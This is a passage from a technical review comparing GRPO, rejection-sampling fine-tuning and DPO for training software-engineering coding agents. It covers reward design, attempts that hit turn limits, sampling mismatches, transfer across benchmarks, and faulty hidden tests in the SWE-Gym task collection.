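Both 32B agents learned with a modified GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If three of eight attempts pass, a pass gets $1 - 2/7 = 0.71$ and a failure gets $0 - 3/7 = -0.43$. These values are 8/7 times the differences from the full group's average, so the *leave-one-out* average changes only the size of the update. Dropping the standard deviation matters more because it removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy tasks.

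Qwen3-32B probably needed no RFT because it already solved about twice as many tasks as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Even so, Cao and colleagues found it hard to train with only a command line, which left about 50 of 64 tasks unsolved. They added a search tool that uses the structure of code and suggests what to search for next. The scaffold also gave the agent hints, such as how to correct a failed command or that few turns remained. They removed the search tool for the final test, and the agent still scored 39.4%.

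In that simpler scaffold, DeepSWE scored 36.4% instead of the 42.2% it reached in its own, so the ranking of the two agents depends on the setup. SA-SWE-32B's clearer advantage is that its training took about half of DeepSWE's 9,180 GPU-hours. Both runs used 512 attempts per training step, but SA-SWE-32B needed 125 steps and DeepSWE about 200, which explains most of the saving. Cao and colleagues also saved time by preparing some environments while other attempts were running, which made rollouts 1.55 times as fast as with a simpler scheduler.

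Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning does not always help. Together AI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, with and without thinking, then applied reinforcement learning to the four models. None had improved after 100 iterations. Before reinforcement learning, they scored slightly below the 40.2% of Yang and colleagues' SWE-smith model, so they were already close to DeepSWE's final level.

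The team does not explain the failure. Copying a teacher's attempts may have left the models with too little variety in their own, whereas Golubev and colleagues' model had copied only attempts it made itself. But the 7B model in Yuan and colleagues' container experiment had learned from Claude's attempts and still gained about three points from reinforcement learning, so teacher data does not always prevent later gains.

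### Tasks that the model solves sometimes

Together AI also tried training on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, with limited gains. Often none of the attempts in a group succeeded. R2E-Gym worked better because its tasks varied in difficulty, so the agent could move on to harder ones as it improved.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty more directly by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on pools of 951 tasks. One pool came from their screened tasks, which another model had solved only some of the time. Training on this pool after the initial warm-up raised the average score on the benchmark to 67.1%. Training on a random sample of unscreened tasks brought no improvement.

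With their full set of 2,699 screened tasks, they trained the same model separately in three scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |

These runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole attempts instead of single tokens. Picking the best score on the benchmark inflates the gains somewhat, but reinforcement learning evidently still helps a model that already scores above 60%.

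The agent also became more careful. In OpenHands, it reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. This extra reading made the attempts longer, raising the average number of turns from 47 to 83.

### What should happen to attempts that hit the limit?

An agent sometimes runs out of turns or context before it submits a patch. Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding these attempts, because in their run many came from agents stuck in a loop. If they are discarded, training never penalizes looping, which can then become more common.

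Together AI does exclude attempts that reach the limit from the update, along with those that run out of time. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten turns without realising it, then edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit. If the patch still passes the tests, the reward reinforces the pointless edits too. In a test with Qwen3-14B, excluding such attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

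The two arguments concern different attempts, because loops are a problem mainly in failed attempts and accidental success is a problem in passing ones. Developers could therefore keep the failures and reduce the reward for the passes. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this. If the tests first pass at turn 50 and the agent continues to turn 200, it earns a reward of 0.25 instead of 1. The paper does not test this rule separately.

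As another compromise, Cao and colleagues leave the attempts out of the update but still count their rewards in the group's average. Du and colleagues keep the test result of any attempt that reaches its turn or token limit. They exclude only attempts spoiled by infrastructure faults or timeouts, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of all attempts.

### When sampling and training disagree

The probability ratio in GRPO's clipped objective goes wrong if the software that generates the attempts uses different probabilities from the training code.

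Golubev and colleagues ran into this when they upgraded vLLM, the program that generated their agent's text. The new version switched on two filters that remove unlikely tokens before sampling. If the filters remove tokens with a combined probability of 20%, a remaining token with a probability of 40% is sampled 50% of the time, but the training code still uses 40%. The agent also never tries the removed tokens, so it cannot discover whether any would have been useful.

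Test scores rose at first because the filters made the agent less erratic, but fell after five to ten iterations. The scores recovered once the team turned the filters off. However, Cui and colleagues made large gains while sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens, so filters don't always disrupt training.

In *mixture-of-experts* models, log-probabilities can differ between sampling and training for another reason. These models process each token with a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and the training code may select different experts from those used during sampling. Du and colleagues recorded the experts selected during sampling and reused them in training. The correlation between the sampling and training log-probabilities rose from 0.9946 to 0.9993.

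### Credit for progress within an attempt

To ease the credit assignment problem, Cui and colleagues add small rewards for steps that make measurable progress. At each step $t$, they calculate a score called a *potential*:

$$\Phi_t = 0.05\, N_t + 0.2\, V_t, \qquad V_t = p_t - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b_t > 0] - 0.5\, b_t$$

$N_t$ measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has seen its contents. $V_t$ measures the state of the code, where $p_t$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and $b_t$ is the share of pass-to-pass tests the agent has broken. The term $\mathbf{1}[b_t > 0]$ is 1 if the agent has broken any pass-to-pass tests and 0 otherwise. The reward for a step is the change in potential, $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$.

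In the DeepChem task, the human fix changes one file. A search that reveals the file's path would add 0.01 to the reward, opening the file would add 0.04, and making the correct edit would add 0.2. Opening the file again would add nothing. If the task also had 100 pass-to-pass tests, breaking one would lower the reward by 0.021, and repairing it would restore the same amount.

Each step also receives 20% of every later reward, and this share shrinks by 10% with each step back from the rewarded one. The step just before the correct edit would therefore earn an extra 0.036. These amounts are small next to the advantage from the final test result, which can be as large as 1.

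A second sandbox repeats each of the agent's edits and runs the hidden tests while the agent works, to track which tests pass during the attempt. The tests ran about four times per attempt and added only two seconds to the total time. The agent never sees the results.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 tasks, with 16 attempts per group:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns per task on Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
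|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% |
| SWE-MILE without milestone rewards | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% |

SWE-MILE also calculates the final-result advantage differently from GRPO, so the version of SWE-MILE without milestone rewards is a better control than GRPO. Adding milestone rewards to that version raised the score by 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro, and reduced the agent's turns by about 30%. Removing the part of the reward that tracks tests lowered the Verified score by 3.1 points, and removing the part that tracks files lowered it by 1.8.

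All these scores come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. The method also keeps one of GRPO's main weaknesses. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, the system discards the group before assigning credit, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

### Learning to recover from a rejected patch

In ordinary GRPO, each attempt starts from scratch, so the agent never practices responding to a failed test. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds this practice. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. For each one that fails, the system restores the repository and has the agent try a second time, with its rejected patch and the test output in view.

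Each attempt keeps its own reward. If the first fails and the second passes, the rewards are 0 and 1, so the agent gets no credit for the bad patch. The group average includes every attempt made. If three of eight initial attempts passed, the five that failed would each get a second attempt, making a group of 13.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 R2E-Gym tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show how often a second attempt rescued a task after the first had failed:

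| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two, with feedback | Rescued with feedback | Rescued by starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| FC-SWE without failure information in training | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% | – |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The GRPO-trained agent did worse when it saw what had gone wrong than when it started afresh, perhaps because it stayed too close to its rejected patch. Even the FC-SWE agent rescued only 15.7% of tasks when it saw the patch without the test output, fewer than with no information.

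FC-SWE's first attempts also improved over the GRPO baseline's, but this comparison is less fair because FC-SWE makes up to twice as many attempts per update. A version that made second attempts without failure information achieved about half of the first-attempt gain but none of the gain in tasks solved within two attempts, so learning to recover depended on seeing the failures.

FC-SWE kept its advantage over GRPO beyond the two attempts used in training, solving 70.7% of tasks with up to eleven attempts, compared with 67.3% for GRPO. These figures overstate what a user could expect, because the agent received the output of the benchmark's hidden tests after every failure. Liufu and colleagues also trained each version only once and chose the FC-SWE checkpoint based partly on 100 of the benchmark's tasks.

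### Do the gains carry over to other work?

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changes to a repository and 700 required some other result in a command-line environment. The team made about one pass through the tasks with GSPO and no supervised stage, updating only a small set of added parameters on 64 H200 GPUs.

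Their reward gives partial credit. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 tests for the requested change earns 0.25, but the reward drops to 0 if the attempt breaks any existing behavior that the tests cover. Passing existing tests earns no credit, so an agent that changes nothing gets no points for them. The model can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails, if some attempts pass more of the new tests than others. Mehta and colleagues did not train a version with a pass-or-fail reward, so the effect of partial credit is unknown.

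They tested the model on six benchmarks. One of them is called DeepSWE but has no connection with the agent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect:

| Benchmark | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
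| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

Every score rose, although three of the gains could individually be due to chance. On SWE-Marathon, which has only 20 tasks, the model went from solving one to solving five. Together, the gains are much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.001 even when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, which share most of their tasks, count only once. All the results come from one training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

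The model seems to have become better at finishing its work. Before training, its median failed attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. After training, the median number of steps on this benchmark also fell from 150 to 98.

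Other studies found less transfer. SA-SWE-32B, which was trained only on repository tasks, improved from 13.75% to 16.25% on an early version of Terminal-Bench, a gain of two tasks out of 80. It improved by little more than a point on each of two web benchmarks. Cao and colleagues used a much smaller model and a narrower set of tasks, and either could explain the difference.

Gains can also carry over between scaffolds, but not always. Liufu and colleagues trained their agents in OpenHands and tested them in SWE-agent, where GRPO still added 11 points. Du and colleagues found that KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team had trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 3.4 points above its base model in Claude Code but 0.4 points below it in OpenHands.

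## Is GRPO better than the other two on equal terms?

Golubev and colleagues' agent gained more from GRPO than from the round of RFT before it. But the GRPO stage also brought more attempts, more updates and a longer context, so the larger gain doesn't show that GRPO is the better method. The team could have used the same attempts for more rounds of RFT, and nobody knows how much that would have improved the agent. *SWE-World* has the same design, with reinforcement learning that starts from fine-tuned models and adds 128 fresh rollouts per update.

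The gain from a second stage also depends on how well the first one went. *DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write programs over several turns in a sandbox, first by fine-tuning them on about 3,000 trajectories from a teacher and then by applying GRPO. On three sets of programming-contest problems, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 14.7% before training, 12.4% after fine-tuning and 15.2% after GRPO. Of GRPO's 2.8-point gain, 2.3 points only recovered what fine-tuning had lost.

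GRPO sometimes needs a fine-tuning stage first. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which covers programming languages with little training data, GRPO stalled when it started from the base model. Most answers contained syntax errors, so the rewards within a group hardly differed. After fine-tuning, the answers compiled and some passed more tests than others, so GRPO could learn from the differences. In such cases, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between the stages.

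A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and give them the same tasks, tests and number of attempts.

### A matched comparison on counting problems

Chaudhry ran such a comparison, though not on a coding agent. Each problem gives a range of integers, operations to apply to them and a question whose answer is a single integer. In one hard problem, the task is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and find the median, which is 652 (the lower of the two middle values). Qwen3-4B-Base answered each problem in one response without tools, and a program marked the answer right or wrong.

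Chaudhry trained the model on three sets of problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems from the mixed set that the untrained model had solved in one to seven of eight tries. On the first two sets, each method used 19,200 sampled answers. For RFT, the untrained model produced all of them, 192 per problem. For GRPO, the model as trained so far produced 64 new answers at each of 300 steps, eight for each of eight problems.

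The scores are for the model's most likely answer on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The comparison in the last row is less even than the others because RFT had only 14,016 answers. But GRPO's lead was nearly as large when both had the same number, so the extra answers don't explain it. Chaudhry planned only the last-row comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the results.

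Poor tuning is unlikely to explain RFT's weaker results. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set, 27 runs in all, and used separate problems to choose the best. GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. RFT didn't lack training either, since on the easy set it processed 47.2 million tokens, almost four times as many as GRPO.

Answers from both methods counted as wrong if they reached a limit of 4,352 tokens. This hurt GRPO more, because its models wrote longer answers. Up to 10.3% of test answers reached the limit in a GRPO run, compared with at most 3.3% in an RFT run. If every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

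On a second test with longer ranges and more operations, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from those scores. In a later check with twice the limit, GRPO trained on the 73 problems led RFT by 15.0 points on the ordinary test and 11.5 on the harder one.

The main weakness of the comparison is that RFT barely worked. Its best score was 2.3 points above the untrained model's, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by that much. So GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its lead over the untrained model. RFT has done far better on coding agents, mostly with trajectories from a teacher model. The comparison also used a single model, trained only a small set of added parameters, and covered one artificial task with no environment to interact with.

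### Repeated RFT came close on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap when they compared the methods on mathematics problems. Their version of RFT samples new answers from the current model in every iteration, as GRPO does, and trains only on the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
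| Repeated RFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Repeated RFT with capped reweighting | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain repeated RFT achieved 84% to 88% of GRPO's gain. With the capped reweighting of older answers, it achieved at least 95%.

The two studies measured accuracy differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers, while Chaudhry's main figures use the most likely answer. Chaudhry also reports figures for sampled answers, and GRPO's lead is even larger in those, at 17 to 25 points.

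A better explanation is how quickly the training data went stale. Xiong and colleagues drew 1,024 problems per iteration from a pool of about 860,000, so the model rarely saw the same problem twice and always learned from recent answers. Chaudhry's RFT models made four to eight passes over one fixed set of answers to at most 100 problems, and those answers soon differed from what the updated model would write. On this reading, the studies compared GRPO with two quite different methods, and only the one that kept sampling new answers could keep up with GRPO.

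Chaudhry agrees that the results don't contradict each other. Most coding agents trained with RFT have used a single batch of trajectories, which is closer to Chaudhry's version, though the batch has usually covered thousands of tasks, as in Xiong and colleagues' setup.

### Fresh attempts, failures or hard tasks?

GRPO differs from one-off RFT in at least three ways that could make it perform better. It samples from the current model, learns from failures as well as successes, and gives more weight to hard tasks.

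Chaudhry tested the value of fresh samples by running three rounds of RFT on the 73 problems, sampling new answers from the latest model before the second and third rounds. The score rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed 3.2 points, or about 30%, of the 10.9-point gap. This estimate is rough because the repeated version also made somewhat more updates, and 3.2 points is not much more than the variation between machines.

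More frequent sampling might have closed more of the gap. The repeated version made about 650 updates per round, while GRPO sampled new answers for every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this effect for DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by changing only how often the model that generated the answers received the latest parameters. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, DPO scored 53.7% with answers generated before training and 58.7% with new answers for every update. Updating the generating model only once every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%.

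Failed samples seem to contribute little to the final score as long as the samples are fresh. Xiong and colleagues' reweighted RFT didn't train on them and finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points behind GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then its answers became much less varied, progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. So the failures may have helped mainly by preserving variety. When the researchers raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28, as in DAPO, RFT kept more variety and did better late in training, still without training on failures.

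RFT may lose variety partly because it keeps training on problems that the model already solves every time, which GRPO ignores. Learning from failed attempts could also matter more than Xiong and colleagues' final scores suggest, since Zhu and colleagues (2025), whom Chaudhry cites, found that penalizing wrong answers without reinforcing right ones often matched GRPO.

After training on the mixed set, 85% of GRPO's improvement came from the hardest third of the test problems, where its accuracy doubled from 29.0% to 58.0%. None of the RFT models scored above 29.7% on those problems. The cause may be RFT's training data, since only 7% of its correct answers in the mixed set came from hard problems.

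But this can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also led by 8.4 points when both methods trained only on easy problems. The GRPO model trained that way still reached 40.7% on the hard ones. Chaudhry had predicted that restricting RFT to the 73 sometimes-solved problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with that restriction than when it trained on the full mixed set.

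That experiment removed the problems the model always or never solved, but among those that remained, easier problems still supplied more correct answers than harder ones. Limiting the number of answers per problem, as Yang and colleagues do for coding agents, would test the explanation better, but Chaudhry did not try it.

Fresh sampling has the most direct support of the three explanations, because Lanchantin and colleagues varied only that factor. How much the other two contribute is less clear.

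### More reliable, or able to solve more?

GRPO could raise pass@1 by making a model more consistent on tasks it already solves occasionally, or by enabling it to solve tasks it couldn't solve before. If it only improves consistency, a developer could get similar results by sampling many attempts from the original model and selecting the best one.

On the counting task, GRPO mainly improved consistency. The average sampled answer was correct 42.5% of the time before training and 70.1% to 77.1% after it. Yet GRPO did not increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries:

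| Model | Average sampled answer | Within 8 tries | Within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT | 51.2–54.4% | 83.0–84.9% | 94.0–96.3% |
| GRPO | 70.1–77.1% | 87.4–92.7% | 95.7–96.7% |

The scores in the last column had little room to rise, because the untrained model had already solved 98 of the 100 problems. A task where the model often failed all 64 tries would be a much better test.

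Golubev and colleagues' coding agent had more room to improve, and its pass@10 rose from 43.0% to 58.4% during reinforcement learning. The same process could explain both this rise and the earlier result. If an agent's chance of solving a task rises from 2% to 20%, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts rises from 18% to 89%. At 2%, the agent can already solve the task, but it usually fails all ten attempts. The counting models show the same pattern, as they improved clearly within eight tries but not within 64. To find out whether the coding agent gained new abilities, someone would have to run the earlier version hundreds of times on the tasks that only the later one solved.

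The distinction matters more for training than for users. Few users would run an agent 64 times on one bug, but GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model finds in a group of eight or ten attempts.

Other results also suggest that GRPO adds few new solutions by itself. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured pass@64 before and after GRPO for three models fine-tuned on different kinds of data. At its best checkpoint, GRPO added 1.2 to 3.8 points. By the end of training, the strongest model had dropped from its peak of 35.2% to 32.0%, below its score before GRPO. The other two models peaked at 26.8% and 28.6%, so the choice of fine-tuning data mattered more than GRPO.

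*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that sampled answers to short programming problems generally became less varied during training. Some changes to the training raised the accuracy of the most likely answer without a similar gain in pass@5.

### EntroPO and DeepSWE

Yu and colleagues claim that preference training can be more effective than online reinforcement learning for coding agents. They cite their EntroPO model, which outscored Together AI's DeepSWE on SWE-bench Verified when each agent could choose among many attempts. EntroPO scored 60.4% in its best run and averaged 59.4% over three runs, against 58.8% for DeepSWE. That is a lead of eight tasks out of 500 in the best run and three on average.

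The agents differ in almost every other respect:

| | EntroPO (KTO variant) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-32B |
| Teacher | GLM-4.5 | none |
| Training tasks | SWE-smith and R2E-Gym | R2E-Gym |
| Context in the test (tokens) | 131,072 | 64,000 |
| One attempt, before training | 37.7% | 23% |
| One attempt, after training | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Best of many attempts | 59.4% | 58.8% |

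EntroPO started almost 15 points ahead of DeepSWE. In single attempts, EntroPO gained 13.9 points from training, including a round of imitating the teacher, while DeepSWE gained 19.2. The case for preference training rests on the final scores, so it doesn't hold up once the starting scores are taken into account. DeepSWE's larger gain doesn't show that GRPO is better, though, since a weaker model has more room to improve.

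Yu and colleagues also credit EntroPO with keeping attempts varied, so that selecting among them improves results more. Selection added 7.8 points for EntroPO and 16.6 for DeepSWE, but the two teams used different selectors, so these gains are little evidence of which method produces more varied attempts. Yu and colleagues note that budgets and scaffolds may differ between the entries they compare.

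### DPO with fresh answers

Ordinary DPO and GRPO differ in two ways at once: the loss, and whether training uses new samples. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by also running DPO on new samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, in separate runs, on chat requests that a reward model scored:

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
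| DPO, answers from before training | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new answers for every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

DPO was clearly worse than GRPO when trained on old answers, but with new ones it was about equal on mathematics and better on chat. The form of the loss seems to have mattered little for mathematics. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, instead of picking one pair at random, made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss.

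If this holds for coding agents, a developer could use DPO with a generating model up to 100 updates behind the one being trained. Rollouts and updates would then spend less time waiting for each other. Nobody has tested this on agents with long trajectories, where DPO's margin can grow much faster than for a short mathematical answer.

Repeated DPO can also do much worse. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 48.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, behind both GRPO and plain repeated RFT. Training settings may explain some of the difference, because online DPO is sensitive to them. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training suddenly diverge until they adjusted a constant in the optimizer. On mathematics, answers could also become drastically shorter if the reference model stayed fixed instead of being updated along with the trained model.

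### Tests on code

The oldest direct comparison on code is also the least favorable to DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama models on programming-contest problems to compare DPO with PPO, the online algorithm from which GRPO derives. On CodeContests, the model could write 1,000 programs per problem, check them against the public examples and submit ten. The 34B model solved 15.2% of the problems after fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which had led it to write meaningless code. Repeated DPO reached 3.2%.

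Xu and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The training data has one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second answer's probability is zero, even if the first has fallen to 0.1 and the third has risen to 0.9. PPO avoids this because its penalty for diverging from the reference model is computed on the new model's own answers.

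The CodeContests pairs came from programs in the dataset, not from the model, which makes such drift more likely. But repeated DPO also did poorly on another benchmark, APPS, where training used the model's own programs whenever one was correct. On the introductory problems, the 34B model solved 38.6% within five tries after fine-tuning, 34.2% after repeated DPO and 44.4% after PPO.

These results call for some caution because tuning mattered more than the choice of method. With a small batch and standard settings, PPO scored 18.0% on the same introductory problems. It reached 44.4% after Xu and colleagues enlarged the batch, normalised the advantages and updated the reference model towards the trained one. DPO's score of exactly zero suggests a failed run, and similar tuning might have fixed it.

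Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, come closest to comparing all three methods on code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write short programs that are both correct and fast. For fine-tuning, they used the fastest correct program for each problem. For DPO, they paired correct programs with wrong ones and fast programs with slow ones. The table gives the share of correct programs on two benchmarks. RLOO is the leave-one-out variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

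| Training | Mercury | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the fastest correct programs | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| DPO, half of the pairs about speed | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| DPO, all pairs about correctness | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| GRPO | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| RLOO | 89.9% | 82.5% |

GRPO beat fine-tuning on both benchmarks, but its results against DPO depended on which preference pairs DPO was trained on. With pairs based only on correctness, DPO was within half a point of GRPO on Mercury and almost six points ahead on EvalPerf, which has 109 problems. That version of DPO had an advantage because GRPO's reward also depended on speed. A correct program received between 1 and 2 points, depending on how fast it was compared with the model's other correct programs.

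The reward had about as much effect as the method. When Feng and colleagues measured speed on easier inputs, which distinguished fast programs from slow ones less clearly, the share of correct programs on Mercury rose from 87.5% to 90.7%. They suspect that GRPO's normalisation magnifies errors in the speed measurements, because correctness declined late in training with GRPO but not with RLOO. A coding agent whose tests give a reward of 1 or 0 would avoid this problem.

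Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, also used all three methods, to train models that repeatedly revise a program after seeing how fast it runs. The fine-tuned and DPO models soon stopped improving. With GRPO, repeated revision raised the share of correct programs from 47% to 62%. But the training data differed greatly:

- Fine-tuning used 58,833 examples in which both the slower and the faster program were correct.
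- DPO used 90,864 examples ranked by speed or memory use.
- GRPO used 984 tasks, after a short round of fine-tuning on 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The GRPO model was explicitly rewarded for turning a wrong program into a correct one, which the datasets for the other two methods did not train directly. Its lead in correctness is therefore expected, and is only weak evidence that GRPO is the better method.

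All of these tests except the revision experiment involve a single response per problem. No published study up to late 2026 appears to compare the methods on coding agents that work on repositories, using equal tasks and equal numbers of rollouts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues come close because they matched their sets of tasks, but they used GRPO in every run and varied only the data.

Their setup gives an idea of how much compute the missing experiment would need. Each run had 80 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, or 10,240 rollouts in total, and took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours. Three GRPO runs with different random seeds would therefore need roughly 500 to 1,200 GPU-hours. RFT and DPO would each have to be tested with the same number of rollouts in two ways, once with all of them drawn from the starting model and once with them drawn in rounds from the latest model.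 Otherwise, GRPO could again do better only because it trains on fresh attempts.

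## What happens when the tests are wrong, or there are none?

RFT, DPO and GRPO all rely on hidden tests to tell good attempts from bad ones. The builders of task collections usually confirm only that these tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. The tests can therefore still reject a correct patch (a *false negative*), for instance because they expect an error message that the issue never mentions. They can also accept a wrong patch (a *false positive*), such as one that breaks a function no test covers.

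In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang and colleagues measured both errors in the SWE-Gym collection, then used GRPO to test how much they affect training.

### Confirming each error by running code

The researchers used two language models as auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They looked for false negatives in three steps:

1. Both models read every check in a task's fail-to-pass tests, along with the issue, the human fix and the related code. They flagged any check that might reject a correct patch.
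2. For each flagged check, each model wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the human fix in the flagged detail. It then ran the tests on the witness.
3. The task counted as faulty if a flagged check rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable answer to the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case. This cleared 171 tasks.

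Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 of them. In about half the cases, the test checks behavior that the issue doesn't require. Other tests pass only with an exact string, an interface that the issue doesn't specify or an arbitrary design choice.

Running the tests proves that they reject the witness, but deciding whether the witness is a fair reading of the issue takes judgment. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample by hand without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged checks, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settles what the test requires. Among 30 unflagged checks, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. The models seem to have flagged too many checks, so the true share may be somewhat below 55%.

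To measure false positives, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests on 512 of the audited tasks. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the human-fixed code but a different output on the patched code, which shows that the patch changed behavior it should have left alone. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. The real share is probably higher, because the rule misses incomplete fixes, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined.

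### When a task is unsolved because its tests are faulty

False positives occur at every level of difficulty, but false negatives are concentrated in the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed 77 in all eight attempts, and 57 of those (74%) had a faulty test that the researchers could not repair. Of the 435 tasks it solved at least once, 85 (20%) had such a test. Human labels from a separate project show a similar contrast, at 61% and 21%.

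Repairing the tasks gave more direct evidence. One task from the moto library has a test that requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which the issue doesn't give. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts at the original task. After the researchers added one sentence stating the message, the model passed seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of passes out of eight rose by 2.1, while on 92 unchanged tasks it stayed the same.

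The team tried to repair 588 tasks and succeeded with only 184. The released collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, contains 1,087 tasks, including the repaired ones.

A pass rate of zero is therefore poor evidence that a SWE-Gym task is hard. This may also partly explain why advice helped Lv and colleagues' teacher with SWE-Gym tasks that it had kept failing. The agent that wrote the advice had seen the human fix, so it could have hinted at requirements missing from the issue.

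### Which errors change the model?

A GRPO group affects the update only if its rewards differ. Over three training runs on the 512 original tasks, rewards differed in 2,365 of the 3,840 groups. The 57 faulty tasks that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those with differing rewards, so the computing time spent on them was mostly wasted.

The 85 faulty tasks that the agent sometimes solved were more harmful. They accounted for 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both auditors upheld. In these groups, the tests often passed some correct patches and failed others because of details the agent could not have known.

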